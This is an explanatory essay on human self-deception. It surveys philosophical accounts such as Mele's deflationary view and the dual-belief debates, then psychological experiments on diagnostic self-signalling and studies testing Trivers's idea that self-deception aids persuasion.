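# Self-deception: theories, evidence and its role in beliefs about AI

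## What self-deception is and how it is possible

People deceive themselves when they acquire or keep a false belief against their own evidence because a desire or fear has biased how they treat that evidence. The philosophers, psychologists and biologists who study self-deception agree on little beyond a rough description like this. They dispute whether people deceive themselves on purpose, and even whether self-deceivers believe what they say they believe. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) lists the stock examples: people who believe, despite strong evidence to the contrary, that their spouses are faithful, that their children are not using drugs, or that they themselves are not seriously ill.

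Mele illustrates the first of these with a story about a married couple, Sam and Sally. Sam has believed for years that Sally would never have an affair, and he used to have good evidence for this. She plainly adored him, showed no interest in other men and condemned adultery. Lately she comes home late from work about two nights a week and often finds excuses to go out alone after dinner. A close friend has told Sam that Sally has been out with a Mr Jones at a theatre and a local lounge. Sam still believes, falsely, that she would never have an affair.

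### Lying to oneself

The obvious model for what Sam has done is ordinary lying. When Sally lies to Sam by saying she was at the office, she knows she wasn't, intends him to believe she was, and hides that intention from him. If self-deception works the same way, Sam is both the liar and the person lied to.

As the deceiver, Sam must believe that Sally is having an affair, but as the deceived he must believe that she is not. He therefore believes both p, the welcome proposition that Sally is faithful, and not-p at the same time. This is called the static paradox. It is a problem because believing something involves, among other things, being ready to reason and act on it, and it is hard to say what a person who believed both p and not-p would be ready to do.

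The dynamic paradox concerns how Sam came to deceive himself. Because lying takes a plan, he would have to carry out his plan while being fooled by it. If he knows that he is dwelling on Sally's kindness in order to forget Mr Jones, her kindness stops reassuring him. If he does not know, it is unclear in what sense the plan is his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a minority of philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible or incoherent. Most try to show that it is possible, either by separating the liar in Sam from the victim or by dropping the comparison with lying.

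### Dividing the mind

Intentionalists keep the comparison and hold that self-deceivers intend to bring about the belief they end up with. The case for this view is stronger than the paradoxes suggest. Sam explains away exactly the facts that threaten his belief and does not look where he would find more of them, which is how people behave when they are choosing means to an end. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Self-Deception*, William Talbott makes this argument. An intention would also explain why we hold Sam partly responsible but would not hold someone responsible for simply mishearing something.

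Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez argue that people can deceive themselves intentionally if the process is spread over time. Suppose an official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she consults the diary and sincerely believes that she is innocent. She never holds both beliefs at once, and by the time the plan works she has forgotten it. Mele accepts that such things can happen. His 2001 book *Self-Deception Unmasked* describes Ike, a forgetful prankster who plants a false entry in his own diary about how brilliant he was in class. But Sam hasn't forged or forgotten anything. He keeps his belief even as new evidence arrives each week, and most everyday self-deception resembles his case more than Ike's.

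David Pears divided the mind into parts that operate side by side. In his account, a subsystem with its own aims, a "separate centre of agency", forms around Sam's wish to believe in Sally. Sam would drop the belief if he noticed how irrational it was, so the subsystem keeps that thought from intervening.

Donald Davidson's account required much less. Marcia Cavell sets out his reasoning in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Normally the mental state that causes a belief is also a reason for it. For example, Sam sees Sally's coat in the hall and so believes she is home. But his dread of losing her causes him to believe she is faithful without being a reason to think so. To make sense of such a cause, Davidson thought, we must picture the mind as several partly independent structures of belief, desire and memory. This picture also makes the static paradox much less of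 a problem. Believing p and, separately, believing not-p is strange but possible. Believing the single proposition "p and not-p" is much harder to make sense of, but a boundary in Sam's mind can stop him from combining the two beliefs.

Mark Johnston asked why Pears's subsystem should be interested in deceiving anybody. Davidson's boundary avoids that question, but the main evidence for it is the irrational behaviour it is meant to explain. Later intentionalists such as Talbott and Bermúdez drop the dual-belief requirement, the claim that a self-deceiver believes both a proposition and its negation, and keep only the intention to acquire a belief. In *Self-deception and Selectivity*, Bermúdez (2017) adds that a person can intend to make himself believe p without intending to deceive himself. These changes resolve the static paradox, but the dynamic paradox remains unless the intention is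 unconscious, as Talbott takes it to be.

### Mele's deflationary account

Mele drops the comparison with lying. His account is deflationary, meaning that it requires neither an intention to deceive oneself nor two contradictory beliefs. He starts from a dictionary sense of "to deceive", which can mean simply to cause someone to believe something false. Mele once told his son that the boy's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but it was false, so he deceived his son in this sense without intending to or knowing the truth. Sam can deceive himself in the same sense, but his error differs from an innocent mistake because a desire produced it.

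Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, restates four conditions from the 2001 book and adds two more. A person S enters self-deception in acquiring a belief that p if:

1. p is false;
2. S treats data that bear on p, or seem to, in a motivationally biased way;
3. this biased treatment causes the belief by a normal ("nondeviant") causal route;
4. the data S has at the time support not-p better than p;
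5. S consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-p;
6. S reaches the belief through reflective, critical reasoning, and wrongly regards that reasoning as properly directed.

Together these are sufficient, which leaves open that someone could be self-deceived without meeting them all. Mele added the last two to accommodate critics and does not himself insist on them. He does not think the fourth is necessary either, since a person who has avoided looking may own a lopsided stock of evidence that really does favour p. Falsity is different. Mele treats it as part of what "deceived" means. If Sally's evenings out turn out to be innocent, Sam was not self-deceived in believing her faithful, however badly he reasoned. (The conditions cover acquiring a belief; Sam keeps an old one, which Mele counts as a second way in.)

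This makes self-deception harder to prove than people who allege it tend to think. Motivated reasoning is a broader category that covers any case in which a wish or fear influences a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is false. An accuser who shows that Sam had a motive, and even that it affected his thinking, has shown only motivated reasoning. To meet Mele's conditions, the accuser must also show that the belief is false and that Sam's evidence counted against it.

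Mele describes four ways in which wanting p to be true can bias how a person treats evidence, and all four could apply to Sam.

- **Negative misinterpretation:** Sam fails to count against p what he would otherwise see counts against it. He asks Sally to explain her absences and accepts what she tells him.
- **Positive misinterpretation:** he takes contrary evidence as support. If she were having an affair she would hide it, he reasons, so her being seen in public with Jones proves that she is not.
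- **Selective focusing:** his attention drifts to the good years and away from the empty evenings.
- **Selective evidence-gathering:** he sets out to investigate fairly, turns up obscure signs of her devotion and misses the obvious signs of the affair.

Self-deception requires no special mental mechanism. People give too much weight to vivid information, judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and look for evidence that confirms the hypothesis they are testing. These biases operate even without a motive, but a desire can trigger them by making favourable facts more vivid or by determining which hypothesis a person tests.

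Mele also accepts that self-deceivers do things on purpose. Sam may deliberately put his friend's report out of his mind because it hurts, and his belief in Sally may survive as a result, but it does not follow that he was trying to preserve the belief. Mele compares him to a man in an unfamiliar kitchen who flips a switch to turn on the light and accidentally starts the garbage disposal.

For evidence that motives bias belief, Mele relies on an experiment that Ziva Kunda published in 1987. She had 75 female and 86 male undergraduates read an article claiming that caffeine endangers women by causing fibrocystic disease, and that advanced stages of the disease are linked to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced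 than light ones, so heavy consumption alone does not explain the women's doubt. When Kunda described the alleged hazards as modest, the gap among the women disappeared. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning but not yet of self-deception, because nothing in the design shows that the doubters were wrong.

### The cost of being wrong

A wish alone does not explain when bias sets in. Mele takes the rest of his explanation from psychologists who study how ordinary people test hypotheses, namely James Friedrich, and Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. They propose that people mainly try to avoid the mistakes that would be worst for them. A person testing a hypothesis p stops and believes p when his confidence in p reaches an acceptance threshold, and stops and believes not-p when his confidence in not-p reaches a rejection threshold. Each threshold depends mainly on how bad it would be for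 the believer to be wrong in that direction (the "error cost") compared with the trouble of finding out more, and it is higher when the mistake would be worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the desire stays the same while the harm of being wrong changes. Josh loves a certain gourmet chocolate and wants it to be true that no exploited farmers produced it. Giving it up needlessly would be a loss, since no other chocolate pleases him as much, while wrongly believing it free of exploitation would do him little harm. To use made-up numbers, suppose he needs only 60 per cent confidence to believe it free of exploitation, but 95 per cent to believe the opposite. When a reassuring leaflet makes him 60 per cent confident, he accepts that it is free of exploitation and stops reading.

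Now suppose that Josh works for an organisation that campaigns against exploitative labour in the chocolate trade. He wants the chocolate to be clean just as much as before, but if he wrongly believes that it is, he fails in his duty to report accurately and loses his credibility. His thresholds for belief therefore swap, to 95 for clean and 60 for tainted, and the same leaflet now leaves him far from believing that the chocolate is clean. He keeps looking for evidence and is alert to signs that the chocolate is tainted.

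A low threshold alone would not make the first Josh meet all of Mele's conditions for self-deception. Mele uses "believes p" for a confidence above one half, and someone who weighed his evidence fairly would not be that confident when it favoured not-p. A low threshold only makes Josh stop testing early, with a small and favourable sample. To believe against the evidence he already has, he must also weigh it badly. Mele argues that error costs affect how people test a belief as well as when they stop. A person frames the question around the mistake he most wants to avoid, so he looks for signs of p, notices them more readily and reads neutral facts as favourable. He need not think of this as a way of avoiding the mistake.

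Sam's self-deception is straight, meaning that he believes what he wants to be true. The same model also covers twisted self-deception, in which a person believes what he wants to be false. For example, an insecure and jealous husband wants his wife to be faithful, and she is, but he becomes sure on flimsy evidence that she is not. His wish cannot explain this belief. But perhaps he most dreads trusting her wrongly, and so missing the chance to protect the marriage from a rival. If so, he will need far more evidence to believe that she is faithful than to believe that she is not.

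Dana Nelkin holds instead that the motive in every case is a desire to hold the belief, which a person can have without wanting the belief to be true. On her view, someone who leaves home convinced that the stove is still on doesn't want it to be on, but he wants to believe that it is because the belief will make him go back and check. Straight and twisted cases then share one kind of motive and differ only in whether the person also wants p to be true. Mele replies that there is no need to restrict the motive to this desire, since others can also cause self-deception, such as wanting not to be wrong about the welcome belief. Mele's account seems to me to fit the jealous husband better, because his fear of being fooled explains his suspicions without a further desire to be suspicious.

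### Why only some wishes bias belief

Bermúdez objects that a desire for p, however strong, often produces no bias towards believing p. In Talbott's example, a driver speeding down a mountain road hears frightening noises when he presses the brakes. He badly wants the brakes to be working properly, but he does not come to believe that they are. Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem and argues that only an intention to believe p can distinguish the cases where bias occurs from those where it does not.

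The harm a mistaken belief would cause easily explains the driver's case, since wrongly trusting the brakes could kill him. It also explains one of Mele's own cases, in which parents and intelligence agents all hope that a young man accused of treason is innocent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, the parents suffer most if they wrongly think him guilty, while his CIA colleagues run a personal risk if they wrongly think him innocent. Bermúdez still objects that people do not deceive themselves every time their motives lower a threshold.

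Marko Jurjako argued that intentionalists face the same problem, since many strong desires never give rise to an intention to believe and intentionalists must explain why some do. Bermúdez answers that the intention can arise from how a person frames his situation. For example, a husband may see believing in his wife as an act of loyalty and part of being the man he wants to be. Mele argued in 2020 that the problem is at least as serious for intentionalists as for him, and his argument is stronger. If the husband's sense of loyalty can explain why he forms an intention, it might equally explain the bias directly, which would make the intention unnecessary. But Mele's side still has a gap, because error costs are too easy to supply afterwards unless someone can establish them before seeing what the person came to believe.

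### Signs of knowing better

Some self-deceivers behave as if they knew the truth. *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception* (Porcher, 2012) discusses Amélie Rorty's example of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who ignores symptoms in herself that any medical student would recognise. She deflects her friends' questions, but she also draws up a detailed will and writes uncharacteristically affectionate letters to distant relatives that hint at farewell. Robert Audi and others conclude that such a person unconsciously believes the unwelcome truth and only avows the opposite.

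Mele thinks suspecting the truth is enough. Androvna can believe that she is well and also believe that there is a significant chance she is not, which is his fifth condition. A similar suspicion would explain why Sam might avoid the friend who told him about Jones. Porcher finds this combination unstable. If the two attitudes come down to a single degree of confidence in her health, it must stay above one half for her to count as believing that she is well, and he thinks her will and letters suggest it is lower. The will is weak evidence, since a one-in-five chance of dying soon is reason enough to write one, but the letters are harder to explain away. Porcher concludes that there may be no fact about whether she believes that she is well or that she is not. Lynch suggests that self-deceivers quite often have more conviction than their evidence warrants but too little to amount to belief.

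Laboratory experiments have not settled whether self-deceived people hold both beliefs. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and found that some who denied hearing their own voice showed the skin responses that go with recognising it. Mele replies that the body may react to a familiar sound at a lower threshold than belief requires, and another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. He raises a related objection to George Quattrone and Amos Tversky's claim to have found dual beliefs in an experiment on tolerance of cold water. The biologist Robert Trivers, who thinks that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition, but Mele points out that an unconscious true belief might expose the deceiver rather than help.

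### Wishful thinking

Critics also object that Mele has only described wishful thinking. Bermúdez holds that self-deceivers, unlike wishful thinkers, intend to produce their belief. Mele suggests that the difference may be that wishful thinkers have less evidence against their belief. Richard Holton adds a case that seems to be neither. Someone might cheerfully admit that she ignores certain facts because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. Holton says she is wilfully ignorant but not mistaken about how she came to hold the belief. Mele's sixth condition excludes her because it requires a person to mistake biased reasoning for sound reasoning.

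If the difference between wishful thinking and self-deception is one of evidence, it is a difference of degree, and a person can move from one to the other without changing how he thinks. When Sally had come home late only once or twice, Sam's confidence in her might have been wishful thinking at worst. After his friend told him about Jones, the same confidence was self-deception.

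## Choosing actions for the good news they bring: Quattrone and Tversky's experiments

Sam misread evidence that reached him from outside. People can also create favourable evidence about themselves by acting as someone with good prospects would. The psychologists Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people choose actions to produce such evidence, in two experiments reported in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984).

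### Causes and signs

The philosopher Kent Bach used baldness as an example at a colloquium on self-deception reported by the Stanford University News Service. Giving up smoking makes a person healthier, but treating baldness does not, even if bald men have more heart disease, because male hormones probably contribute to both conditions. Bach suspected that some men who had never minded being bald might now start treatment anyway. For them, treatment would be a diagnostic action, which is evidence of a good outcome or trait but does not cause it.

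The best-known case is that of the Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whether to save them, so good works could not earn them a place in heaven. But they saw good works as a sign of having been chosen, and found them as essential as Catholics did. In a 1985 article Tversky and Quattrone argued that a Calvinist may have an even stronger motive to behave well, because a Catholic can make up for a sin with good deeds or confession, while a single sin is enough to show a Calvinist that he is not among the chosen.

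How much a person can learn from her own action depends on why she did it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people have a healthy heart. After exercise, 80 per cent of people with a healthy heart can bear cold water for longer than before, but only 20 per cent of people with an unhealthy heart can. A woman lasts longer, and she did nothing to bring this about. By Bayes' rule, her probability of having a healthy heart should rise from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, since (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If she does not last longer, it should fall to 20 per cent.

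Now suppose that she forces herself to hold on. She would have lasted longer with either kind of heart, so both the 0.8 and the 0.2 become 1, and the formula gives 50 per cent, which is where she started. She can get to 80 per cent only by overlooking that she tried. If she puts even odds on having tried, the two figures become 0.9 and 0.6, and she ends up at 60 per cent.

### The cold-water experiment

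In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates who thought they were in a study of athletics held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), most managed only 30 or 40 seconds. The experimenters then told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which brings better health and a longer life. They told half the students that people with the better heart tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other half the opposite. All the students then pedalled an exercise bike and put their arms back in the water.

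Most of the students shifted in the direction they believed was healthy. Those who had heard that a good heart increases tolerance lasted about 12 seconds longer on average than before, while the others gave up nearly 8 seconds sooner. A wish to look tough in front of the experimenters cannot explain why the second group gave up sooner, though it might explain why the first group lasted longer.

Afterwards the experimenters asked the students whether they had changed their times on purpose. Twenty-nine of the 38 denied it and nine admitted it, though many of the nine blamed a change in the water's temperature, according to PsyBlog. About 60 per cent of those who denied it believed that they had the healthier heart, compared with about 20 per cent of those who admitted it. Tversky told the Stanford colloquium that denying the attempt to oneself is "an essential step" towards concluding that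 one is in better health. In the invented example, denial keeps the woman at 80 per cent when she should be at 50.

The shift in times is much stronger evidence than the answers about hearts, because the 20 per cent figure represents only two of nine people. Some of the deniers may also have been telling the truth. Expecting to feel less pain can make pain easier to bear, and a student who lasted longer for that reason had not tried to. Given what the experimenters had told him, he could reasonably conclude that his heart was healthy. A denier was self-deceived about trying, in Mele's sense, only if he had tried, and average times cannot show which students had.

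### The voter's illusion

The second experiment concerned voting, where one person's vote almost never changes the outcome. Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides an election. In the set-up described in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' notes, each student imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. Under one theory, supporters of the two parties turn out at equal rates and the independents decide the result. Under the other, the independents split evenly, so the party that gets more of its own supporters to the polls wins.

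A single vote has the same effect on the result under both theories. But under the second, a student who votes can take her decision as a sign that other supporters of Party A, who think much as she does, are voting too, and therefore that her party will win. Students given the second theory were more likely to say they would vote, and more likely to think that their own decision would affect whether other supporters voted.

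That second answer is the illusion, since a private decision to vote does not cause anyone else to vote. Wanting to vote is less clearly a mistake. According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, which makes a vote worth casting if it is a sign that millions of others will vote too. Under causal decision theory, only the vote's effects matter, so the reasons to vote are the same in both elections.

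Wikisum objects that people may not do what they say they would do on a questionnaire. The students may also have felt a stronger duty to their party when its turnout was going to decide the election, whatever they thought their vote would signal. In any case, the experiment isn't evidence of self-deception, because a voter can know exactly why she is voting and still find it encouraging, whereas the cold-water student has to be unaware of what he is doing.

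### Baron's hope

The psychologist Jonathan Baron discusses self-deception in his rationality textbook, *Thinking and Deciding*, as part of how to form beliefs rationally. He discusses voting in a later chapter on social dilemmas. According to *Thinking and Deciding: A Chapter by Chapter Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, he holds that people fail to distinguish causal from diagnostic influence, and that one of the main reasons they give for voting is that it will make similar people vote.

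Baron thought that teaching people about such errors might weaken self-deception. In a passage from the 1988 edition that Mele quotes, he says that people who know their thinking is poor "will not believe its results". He hoped that a book like his would help more people recognise poor thinking and so make it a less "handy means of self-deception".

The cold-water results give this some support. Most of the students who admitted trying to change their times did not believe the good news, but they had tried anyway. So recognising a trick may keep it from working without stopping people from trying it.

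### Did the students hold two beliefs?

Quattrone and Tversky accepted the dual-belief requirement. They argued that many of the deniers were not just biased, but believed both that they had not tried to shift their tolerance and, without being aware of it, that they had.

Mele grants that many of the students tried, and that most of those who denied it were sincere. But he objects that the second belief, that the student was trying, is not needed to explain why he kept his arm in the water. It is enough that he wanted a good diagnosis and believed that lasting longer would be a sign of one. Mele compares him to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love and thinks they would love her if she were a successful lawyer. She sincerely believes that she simply wants to be a lawyer, and her behaviour can be explained without a hidden belief about her real motive.

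Mele still thinks the deniers may have been self-deceived. The wish for a healthy heart that made them try could also have led them to believe that they hadn't tried. He borrows Quattrone and Tversky's suggestion that most people think they cannot control their pain threshold, which makes it easy to believe that a change in it was not deliberate. The wish could bring that thought to mind while drawing attention away from how much the water hurt.

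Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that this requires too much of motivation. They argue that whatever makes a student hold on has to register both when he would naturally have stopped and when he actually stops, and that it produces evidence as well as interpreting it. They are right that producing evidence goes beyond the four ways of treating evidence that Mele lists, which all start from evidence that already exists. But the student still does not need the second belief, because he can resist the urge to pull his arm out without forming any view about when he would otherwise have stopped. Tversky later sounded closer to Mele when he told the Stanford colloquium that self-deception is more like a cover-up, in which one part of the mind fails to pass on information, than a direct contradiction between two beliefs.

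### Self-signalling

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec treat the cold-water students as the typical case of self-deception. In their model, which Prelec first developed with Ronit Bodner, one part of the mind chooses actions and another part works out what those actions reveal. People care about some characteristic of theirs that they cannot observe directly, and so they choose partly for what the choice will tell them. This is self-signalling. The value of an action x to someone whose true characteristic is θ° is

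V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

The first term, u, is the ordinary value of the action. For a student in the experiment, this is mostly the discomfort of x seconds in cold water. The second term is the value of the news. For each possible characteristic θ, v(θ) is how good or bad it would be for the person to discover that they have it, and p(θ | x) is how probable it seems to them after seeing themselves do x. The sum covers every θ, and λ is the weight the person gives to news.

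The result depends on how well people understand their own motives. Suppose the woman from the earlier example has reached the point where she would naturally stop, and has lasted no longer than before. Let v be 1 for a healthy heart and 0 for an unhealthy one. If she stops, her probability of a healthy heart is 20 per cent. If she holds on and takes her new time at face value, it is 80 per cent, so she gains 0.6λ and will hold on if the disutility of the extra pain is less than that. If she fully understands what she is doing, holding on leaves her at 50 per cent and she gains 0.3λ, so understanding her motive only halves her incentive to cheat.

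This asymmetry is why the Calvinist must avoid even a single sin. It also explains a real incident described by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec. At a gathering of doctoral students, one who had little to show for some six years of work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said that she was never going to finish it, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. Her prediction that she would finish on time was weak evidence that she would, but predicting failure would have been excellent evidence of it. She may have believed her announcement, but she may also have half known that it was worthless and made it because the alternative was worse.

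To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. Students earned two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. The students then saw the same characters in a new order. This time they guessed whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, classified it once they saw it, and earned two cents for each correct answer. The three best performers could also win $40. This bonus depended on the classifications for some students and on the guesses for the others.

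Students changed classifications to match their guesses, even though this could not make the guesses more accurate. It could only make them feel that they were guessing well, at the risk of losing money on the classifications. When the bonus rewarded classifications, they switched to agree with their guess on 18.3 per cent of trials and away from it on 11.7 per cent, a difference that ordinary inconsistency would not produce. When the bonus rewarded guesses, they switched to agree on 23.4 per cent of trials and away on 8.6 per cent, so the gap more than doubled.

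The students with a moderate bias confirmed about 63 per cent of their guesses and became more confident when they did. Those with the strongest bias confirmed about 76 per cent and gained no confidence, but tended to lose some when they admitted a wrong guess. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec did not measure awareness directly, but they infer that the second group suspected what they were doing, since nobody can guess coin-flips correctly three times out of four. The most biased students also confirmed their guesses unusually fast, which might mean that they had stopped looking carefully at the characters, although they had been the most accurate group in the first phase. If the inference is right, it is discouraging for Baron, because these students went on deceiving themselves at a cost even when it no longer made them feel better.

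### Why vagueness helps

A different remedy is to give people less room to misdescribe what they did. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) distinguished observing something from intervening to bring it about. Someone who merely observes her fast time may learn about her abilities from it, but she learns much less if she produced it deliberately. They proposed that people deceive themselves by treating their interventions as observations, and that they can do this only when the situation is imprecise enough.

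In four experiments, participants tracked dots on a screen and tried to go as quickly as they could. The experimenters told some that speed indicated above-average intelligence and others that it indicated below-average intelligence. Participants shifted their speed in the flattering direction when the feedback was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

The same three psychologists, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, later studied how people describe their own effort. In *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), they told women that pain tolerance indicated how good their skin would be in future. The women's tolerance changed in the favourable direction, but their ratings of how hard they had tried moved in the opposite direction. The researchers found the same pattern when people searched for hidden pictures in a task that supposedly revealed self-control.

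*Effort denial in self-deception* explains this without assuming that people hold two contradictory beliefs. People are unsure how far they chose an action and how far it just happened to them, and they give more weight to whichever explanation suits them. In the invented example, the woman who thought there was an even chance that she had tried ended up at 60 per cent. If she persuades herself that the chance she tried is only one in ten, she gets to about 75 per cent. She has a single, uncertain belief about her effort, and she has let it shift in the direction that suits her.

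It is unclear whether anyone has directly replicated the cold-water experiment. The women's pain study comes closest, but it tested a different trait.

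## Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others: Trivers, Simler and Hanson

The cold-water students could gain only good news by fooling themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers thought self-deception had a more practical use. He proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because believing a falsehood helps them convince others of it.

Trivers became known in the early 1970s for working out where the interests of relatives and mates diverge. According to Quillette's *The Many Roots of Our Suffering* (2026), he reasoned that a child is fully related to itself but only half related to a sibling, so it wants more than the equal share its parents would prefer to give it. Even close relatives can therefore gain by deceiving one another.

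Trivers proposed an evolutionary explanation for self-deception in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals routinely deceive each other, he argued, natural selection will favour those that can spot deceit. That will in turn favour "a degree of self-deception, rendering some facts and motives unconscious", so that deceivers do not give themselves away. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Pinker (2011) suggested that this sentence might contain more insight for its length than any other in the social sciences. But Trivers was a theorist and, according to Scientific American, did not test the idea until he met the psychologist William von Hippel.

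### Why believing one's own lie could pay

Suppose Sally wants Sam to believe that Mr Jones is only a friend. If she knows this is false, she may hesitate or fidget when Sam asks about him. She also has to keep both the true story and the false one in mind, which takes effort. And if Sam finds out, he will be angrier than if she had been honestly mistaken. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception solves all these problems. If Sally has persuaded herself that Jones is only a friend, she has nothing to hide and only one story to remember, and she can later say sincerely that she meant no harm. They add that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they have earned, which helps them socially even when they are not lying about anything specific.

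Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by separating conscious memories and attitudes from unconscious ones. Pinker goes further and says that the term "self-deception" is useful only where a person has two representations of the same fact, an inaccurate one that impresses other people and an accurate one that keeps the person in touch with reality. This brings back something like the dual-belief requirement, along with Mele's worry that a hidden true belief might be revealed. The evolutionary argument doesn't need a hidden true belief, because Sally would get the same advantages if she had misread the evidence about her feelings in the ways Mele describes and no longer knew the truth.

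Pinker accepts Trivers's argument only where there is someone else to fool. Psychologists often extend it to people who are over-optimistic in order to motivate themselves, which he thinks is a mistake. If a venture with a 35 per cent chance of success is worth attempting, a man who attempts only what he thinks has a better than 50 per cent chance would go ahead if he wrongly believed the chance was 70 per cent. He would also go ahead if he knew the true figure and was willing to try anything above 30 per cent. The lower threshold is better because he will use the same belief for other decisions, such as how much to borrow, and a false figure would distort those too. A false belief can still be useful when he has other people to persuade, because lowering his own threshold does nothing to convince them.

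### Paying people to persuade

If Trivers was right, people should become more overconfident when they expect to have to convince someone. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in experiments published in 2019. In the first, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

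Participants who expected to persuade someone put their chance of being in the top two of their group at 62.0 per cent on average, against 57.8 per cent for the controls. Half of each group was in the top two, so an unbiased average would have been 50 per cent. Both the persuaders and the controls were therefore overconfident, and expecting to persuade others added about four points.

This result is fragile, because without one member of the control group, who gave a probability of 5 per cent, the difference is no longer statistically significant. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people, they found a larger gap, 60.8 per cent against 54.4, which would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. They also looked for, but did not find, signs that people had raised their opinion of themselves to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy looking forward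 to a good result or to appear consistent.

To find out whether confidence helped, they varied it at random. Each contestant saw one ball from an urn of 20, which held 15 black balls if the contestant was in the top two and five if not. A black ball suggested a place in the top two, but a quarter of the balls in each urn were misleading, so two people who had done equally well could differ in confidence by luck. The contestants then sat opposite four "employers" in turn and were free to exaggerate when they told each one, in a single sentence, the probability that they were in the top two.

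Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about a third of a point. Part of this effect remained after Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so the employers seem to have picked up something in the contestants' manner, as Trivers's theory requires. But the benefit is small, because at that rate the four extra points of confidence people gained from expecting to persuade would raise an employer's estimate by less than a point and a half.

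The results also contradicted Schwardmann and van der Weele's prediction that real confidence would matter more to employers who were better at spotting lies. To test this, they gave the employers in a third of the sessions a three-minute lesson in the signs of lying. These employers did not respond to confidence at all, but they picked out the people who had done well. At face value this counts against Trivers, because believing one's own story should help most against someone skilled at spotting lies. However, by chance, very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, which made it hard to separate their confidence from their ability, and Schwardmann and van der Weele draw no conclusion from the result.

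*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. The study asked 73 first-year students in London to predict their own next grade and those of the others in their tutorial group, most of whom they had only just met. Classmates also overrated the students who overrated themselves, both then and six weeks later. The classmates had little else to judge by, as their predictions were unrelated to the grades people actually received. But the study didn't vary the students' confidence at random, so another trait, such as talkativeness, might have impressed both the students themselves and their classmates.

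In a study that followed 894 high-school boys for two years, those who were overconfident about sport became more popular, but according to Scientific American those who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers suggested that sport may have mattered more to teenage boys. That may be so, but a similar explanation could be given for almost any failed prediction.

### Debaters who come to believe their own side

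In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) studied persuasion in writing. After a general-knowledge test, some participants wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their own scores, with a reward for accuracy. Others made the estimate first. Those who wrote the essay first were more confident, and when they could choose which ten of their answers to check, their choices tended to bring good news. More confident people also wrote more persuasive essays. Since readers of an essay cannot see or hear its author, hiding the signs of lying cannot be the only way confidence persuades.

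These participants gave their estimates after they had made their case, so arguing may have changed their minds. Self-persuasion occurs when a person's private beliefs shift towards a position they have to argue for. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured it among 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, so a difference in belief between the two sides very likely results from the assignment.

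One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked them how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They could win money for a correct answer, whichever side of the debate it helped.

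After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' beliefs about facts like this were 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards whatever would help its case. They were also 6 points apart on how likely it was that the side in favour would win most of the same debates in other rooms. Each of these gaps is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two sides did not clearly differ before the debate on a third measure, how they divided money between charities. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about 21 per cent of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Even so, the side that debaters had been given affected their factual beliefs more than their own politics did.

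The debaters heard the opposing case for an hour and could then list more arguments for it, but the gaps did not close. Most of the difference in factual beliefs remained the next day, after they had taken part in at least one other debate. Experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted less than half as much as novices' did, but their beliefs about which side would win shifted just as much.

Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50, which made no difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was about five points with the larger prize instead of nine, but that could have been chance. If the debaters had only been pretending to agree with their side, the larger prize should have led them to answer more honestly, so they probably believed what they said.

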